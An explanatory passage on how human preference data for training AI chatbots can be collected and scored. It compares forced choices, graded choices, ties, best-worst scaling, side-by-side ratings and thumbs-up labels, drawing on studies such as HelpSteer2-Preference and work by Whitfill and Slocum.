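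Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can be. They measure it by dividing the best possible average value to users by the average value that a training method achieves. In their model, values run from 0 to 1, each person follows Bradley-Terry, and a number β describes how consistently people choose what they value more. With one choice per person, every method has a worst case of at least

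(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If β is 5, people choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and the worst case is about 2.5, meaning users get only about 40% of the value they could have had. Ordinary RLHF has a worst case at least about twice as bad, and it can be much worse when training keeps the chatbot close to the original model, as it usually does. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a chatbot that no rival would beat in most comparisons, roughly achieves the lower limit. The typical loss could be much smaller than in these worst cases.

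*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that a developer can't learn the average reward from choices without knowing who made each one. This problem also affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a chatbot on choices without a separate reward model.

### Asking how much a difference is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The reward model then learns to score the two responses so that the difference between the scores matches that amount. To correct for annotators who tend to name larger sums, the researchers suggest dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

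They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five annotators, who said that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing. They then ran three experiments comparing DPO with a version that uses the amounts.

The first test used pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which chatbot they preferred overall. The version of DPO with amounts favoured the preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those, the version with amounts was correct 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%, counting either chatbot as correct if the annotator was indifferent. This is good evidence that the amounts contained useful information about priorities, at least for the annotators who gave them.

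In the second experiment, a small language model trained on simulated preferences achieved a 50% higher average reward with exact reward differences than with choices. Real people would make errors when reporting how strongly they prefer one option, so this result probably overstates the benefit.

In the third experiment, which used the real amounts, models trained with the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without). The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when pairs with larger amounts counted for more. Ordinary DPO did better on differences of style (66.7% against 55.6%). Training on amounts therefore changed which pairs the model got right more than it improved overall accuracy. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the version with amounts won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 and ordinary DPO won 3.8%, but with 500 prompts that difference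 could easily be chance.

Money is also an imperfect measure of preference. The annotators paid nothing, so they had no financial reason to name accurate amounts. People may also put a higher price on the option they would not choose, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets. The amounts didn't follow a logistic curve, which Whitfill and Slocum count against Bradley-Terry. This is weak evidence because the model describes how choices vary when people compare the same two responses repeatedly, not how differences in value vary from one pair to another.

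### What a slightly richer answer can record

Annotators can record some of the missing information without naming an amount. The table shows how the 100 people in the bread example might answer in different formats.

| Format | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 70 choose A, 30 choose B | A wins |
| Choice, with a tie for small differences | 70 call a tie, 30 choose B | B wins |
| Graded choice | 70 say A is slightly better (1 point each), 30 say B is much better (3 points each) | B wins, 90 to 70 |
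| Thumbs up for anything worth 5 or more | A gets 70, B gets 100 | B wins |
| Score out of 10 | A averages 5.2, B averages 6.9 | B wins |

These results depend on how people use the options. If the 30 people who prefer B say only that it is "better", worth 2 points, A wins 70 to 60. If people give a thumbs up only to responses worth 7 or more, A wins 70 to 30. Each format that records strength of preference therefore brings back some of the scale-use problem that plain choices avoid.

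### Graded choices

Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using this strength, which they coded as *m* = 1, 2 or 3:

- **Margin.** Subtract *m* from the difference between the two rewards before calculating the loss. The model then has to put the winner further ahead when the preference is strong.
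- **Scaling.** Multiply the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by *m*. This is like including a pair three times if one response is much better, without requiring any particular gap between the rewards.

They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with an accepted better response.

| Training labels | Score |
|---|---|
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with margins | 91.5 |
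| Choices, with scaling | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then choices, ignoring strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices, with scaling | 93.7 |

Ratings and choices worked about equally well on their own, as long as training made good use of preference strength. Combining them gave the best result, but the differences are small. One point is roughly 30 test pairs, and the researchers tuned each model's training settings separately. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the next release in the series, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) called RewardBench no longer relevant because leading models scored above 95% and irrelevant features, such as the formatting of maths answers, gave away some of the correct choices.

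The strength labels in the newer dataset show how differently annotators can use the same scale. The dataset contains 40,476 pairs, judged by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators hired through the company Scale AI mostly said "better", while those hired through another company, Translated, gave more hedged answers. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgments, or the multilingual prompts that Translated's annotators judged may have been easier, with smaller differences between responses. A developer who combined the two sets of labels without adjustment could give one company's annotators more influence for reasons unrelated to quality.

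Carterette and colleagues found that assessors of search results agreed poorly about which preferences were "definite". Averaging over several annotators makes measurements of preference strength more reliable, but other distortions may remain. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that differences in response length can affect the scale fitted to preference data even when the strength of preference hasn't changed.

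### Ties and "neither"

When people must choose one of two options, an even split can mean that they disagree or that they are indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this ambiguity, which a tie option helps to resolve. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument for collecting three-way or richer answers when groups of users have systematically different preferences.

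One extension of Bradley-Terry, introduced by the statistician Roger Davidson, treats ties as evidence that two items are close. If the items have strengths *a* and *b*, then

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

where ν describes how readily people call a tie. If ν is 1, two equal items tie 33% of the time. If one is nine times as strong as the other, they tie 23% of the time and the stronger one wins 69%. The standard DPO loss has no place for ties, as *TODO* (2024) points out, so developers who use it have to change the loss or discard the tied pairs.

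Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to discourage neutral answers and make annotators look harder for differences. In 22% of pairs, however, the annotators disagreed so evenly that their average answer rounded to zero, and the researchers excluded those pairs from training. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest instead that annotators call a tie unless one response is significantly better. This would stop many trivial preferences from outweighing a few important ones, but it would hide small differences that may matter when both responses are good.

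An ordinary tie doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. Annotators for both NVIDIA datasets could answer that neither response was valid, which supplies a crude zero point. Because those answers didn't identify a winner, the researchers removed them, but a developer could use them to train a separate filter for unacceptable responses.

### The best and worst of four

In best-worst scaling, an annotator picks the best and worst of four items, which gives the order of five of the six pairs. If A is best and D is worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. Researchers usually score each item by the percentage of times people picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

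In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared the reliability of best-worst scaling and a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 words and short phrases. They used the split-halves method, which divides the annotations into two halves and correlates the scores each half produces. With ten annotations per term in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

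Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three annotations per term, compared with ten for ratings. But each annotation covers four terms, so annotators read each term 12 times instead of 10. This still saves time if reading is almost instant, as with single words. For long AI responses, reading could take most of the time, and annotators would also have to remember four responses at once.

*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) extended the method to whole tweets, but tweets are much shorter than most AI responses. The method's scores also have no neutral point. A term scores zero when people choose it as best as often as worst among the terms shown with it, even if they don't consider it neutral.

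### Ratings made side by side

Annotators can also score two responses while looking at both. Their leniency and drift then largely cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, as they do in a choice, but the scores still show whether the responses are good. Working side by side can also make detailed marking more consistent, as Song and colleagues found with German translations.

NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), contained 37,120 responses that about 200 annotators rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated both responses in a pair and then said which was better. The difference between the two helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference. The correlation is this high partly because the same people gave the ratings and the preference in one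 sitting, so it doesn't show that separate groups would agree as well.

The choices still added information. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record every difference people notice, so a choice can separate two responses that both deserve a 3.

### A single thumbs up or down

A thumbs up or down rates a single response, so chatbot users can give it during an ordinary conversation. It shows whether the response met the user's standard, which a choice between two responses can't show, but it doesn't separate an adequate response from an excellent one. It also loses much of the precision of a finer score, as the earlier calculations showed, and depends on standards that differ from person to person.

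Developers can train directly on such labels. Whitfill and Slocum cite KTO, which uses binary ratings instead of pairs. Developers can also combine the two formats, using choices to rank the responses to a prompt and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to show which are acceptable. But users who rate responses may differ from those who don't, so a developer would need to check the results against labels from a random sample of conversations.

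### Combining comparisons with a few reliable ratings

The study of Chinese paintings by Zhao and colleagues, in which comparisons ordered the paintings more consistently than ratings did, also shows how to combine the two. The researchers used the comparisons to set the order and a few ratings to fix the scale. They did this separately for each of the 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic quality:

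1. **Choose anchors.** They looked for two paintings at each of the score levels 2, 3 and 4, choosing those on which the experts' scores differed least. This gave three to six anchors per combination. They avoided levels 1 and 5 because scores behave differently at the ends of a scale.
2. **Learn from the comparisons.** Every painting started with an Elo rating of 1,500. After each comparison, the winner gained points and the loser lost them, with larger changes for unexpected results. Between two new paintings that were not anchors, for example, the winner would rise to 1,516 and the loser would fall to 1,484.
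3. **Pull the anchors back.** Each anchor had a target rating based on its score, with 400 points between levels. After each pass through the comparisons, the researchers moved every anchor 15% of the way towards its target. An anchor with a target of 1,900 and a current rating of 1,700 would move to 1,730. They made 150 passes.
4. **Convert to scores.** They converted each final rating, q, to a score between 1 and 5 with an S-shaped curve, score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b)). They chose a and b to fit the anchors from all 15 combinations at once.

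To check the result, the researchers repeated the process with Davidson's model instead of Elo. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points, or 0.282 without the pull towards the anchors. Both methods ranked the paintings in almost the same order either way, with rank correlations of 0.995 with the pull and 0.999 without it. The anchors therefore brought the scores closer together without improving agreement on the order.

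This agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, because both methods used the same anchors and an error in an anchor's rating would affect both. The researchers also compared several settings by how well the two methods agreed, so the final agreement was probably somewhat higher than it would be on new paintings. Still, the ratings took far less time than the comparisons, and the method needed reliable scores for only a few paintings.

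Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of losing the scale by training an AI model to score paintings using its own pairwise judgments. When they trained it on the majority verdict for each pair, it gave paintings an average score of 4.27, compared with 2.95 in the combined expert data. When they first converted the judgments to Elo ratings and spread those over the 1 to 5 scale, the average was 2.84. The second model's scores also had a higher rank correlation with the experts' average ratings, at 0.62 compared with 0.53. Spreading scores over the whole scale tends to bring their average near the middle, so the closer average is weaker evidence of improvement than the higher correlation.

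This method would be harder to apply to AI responses. A few anchors could fix the scale for a whole category of paintings because comparisons connected all the paintings in it. Typical preference data has no comparisons between prompts, so each prompt would need its own anchor unless a reward model could learn the scale from ratings on other prompts. Training on ratings first and then on choices is not enough to preserve a scale. Wang and colleagues used this order in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to train the model whose outputs ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

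### What developers collect now

Graded comparisons are common in recent public datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, reports training a reward model on 82,000 pairs. The sources include *HelpSteer2*, which contains ratings of several attributes, and *HelpSteer3*, which contains graded choices. The developers also generated pairs in which a stronger model wrote the bad response and a weaker model wrote the good one, partly by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. How the responses were made determines the label, so no annotator has to choose.

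Developers can often check answers to maths and coding problems automatically. Human judgments remain important for tasks that have no such check, such as writing stories. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025.

### Which format for which purpose?

| Purpose | Suitable format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of several responses to one prompt | Choices, with ties | Only the order matters, and people often agree on it more than on scores |
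| Remove responses below a fixed standard | Ratings with a description of each level, or thumbs up or down | Choices have no zero point |
| Rank many words or other very short items | Best-worst choices among four | Each answer orders five pairs, and reading is quick |
| Train a chatbot when some mistakes matter much more than others | Choices with strength or a stated amount | Plain choices count a fatal error and a clumsy phrase equally |
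| Serve groups with different needs | Ratings or graded choices, with a record of who gave each answer | Anonymous choices can hide a minority's strong preference |
| Produce scores that people can interpret | Many comparisons and a few ratings on which experts agree | Comparisons set the order and ratings fix the scale |

Ratings alone are not enough for the fourth purpose. On a five-point scale, a dangerous medical error can lower a rating by at most four points and a clumsy phrase might lower it by one, although the error is 500 times as important in Whitfill and Slocum's example. A developer who already knows which mistakes are most serious could instead give more weight in training to the prompts where they occur, without asking annotators to put a value on every difference.
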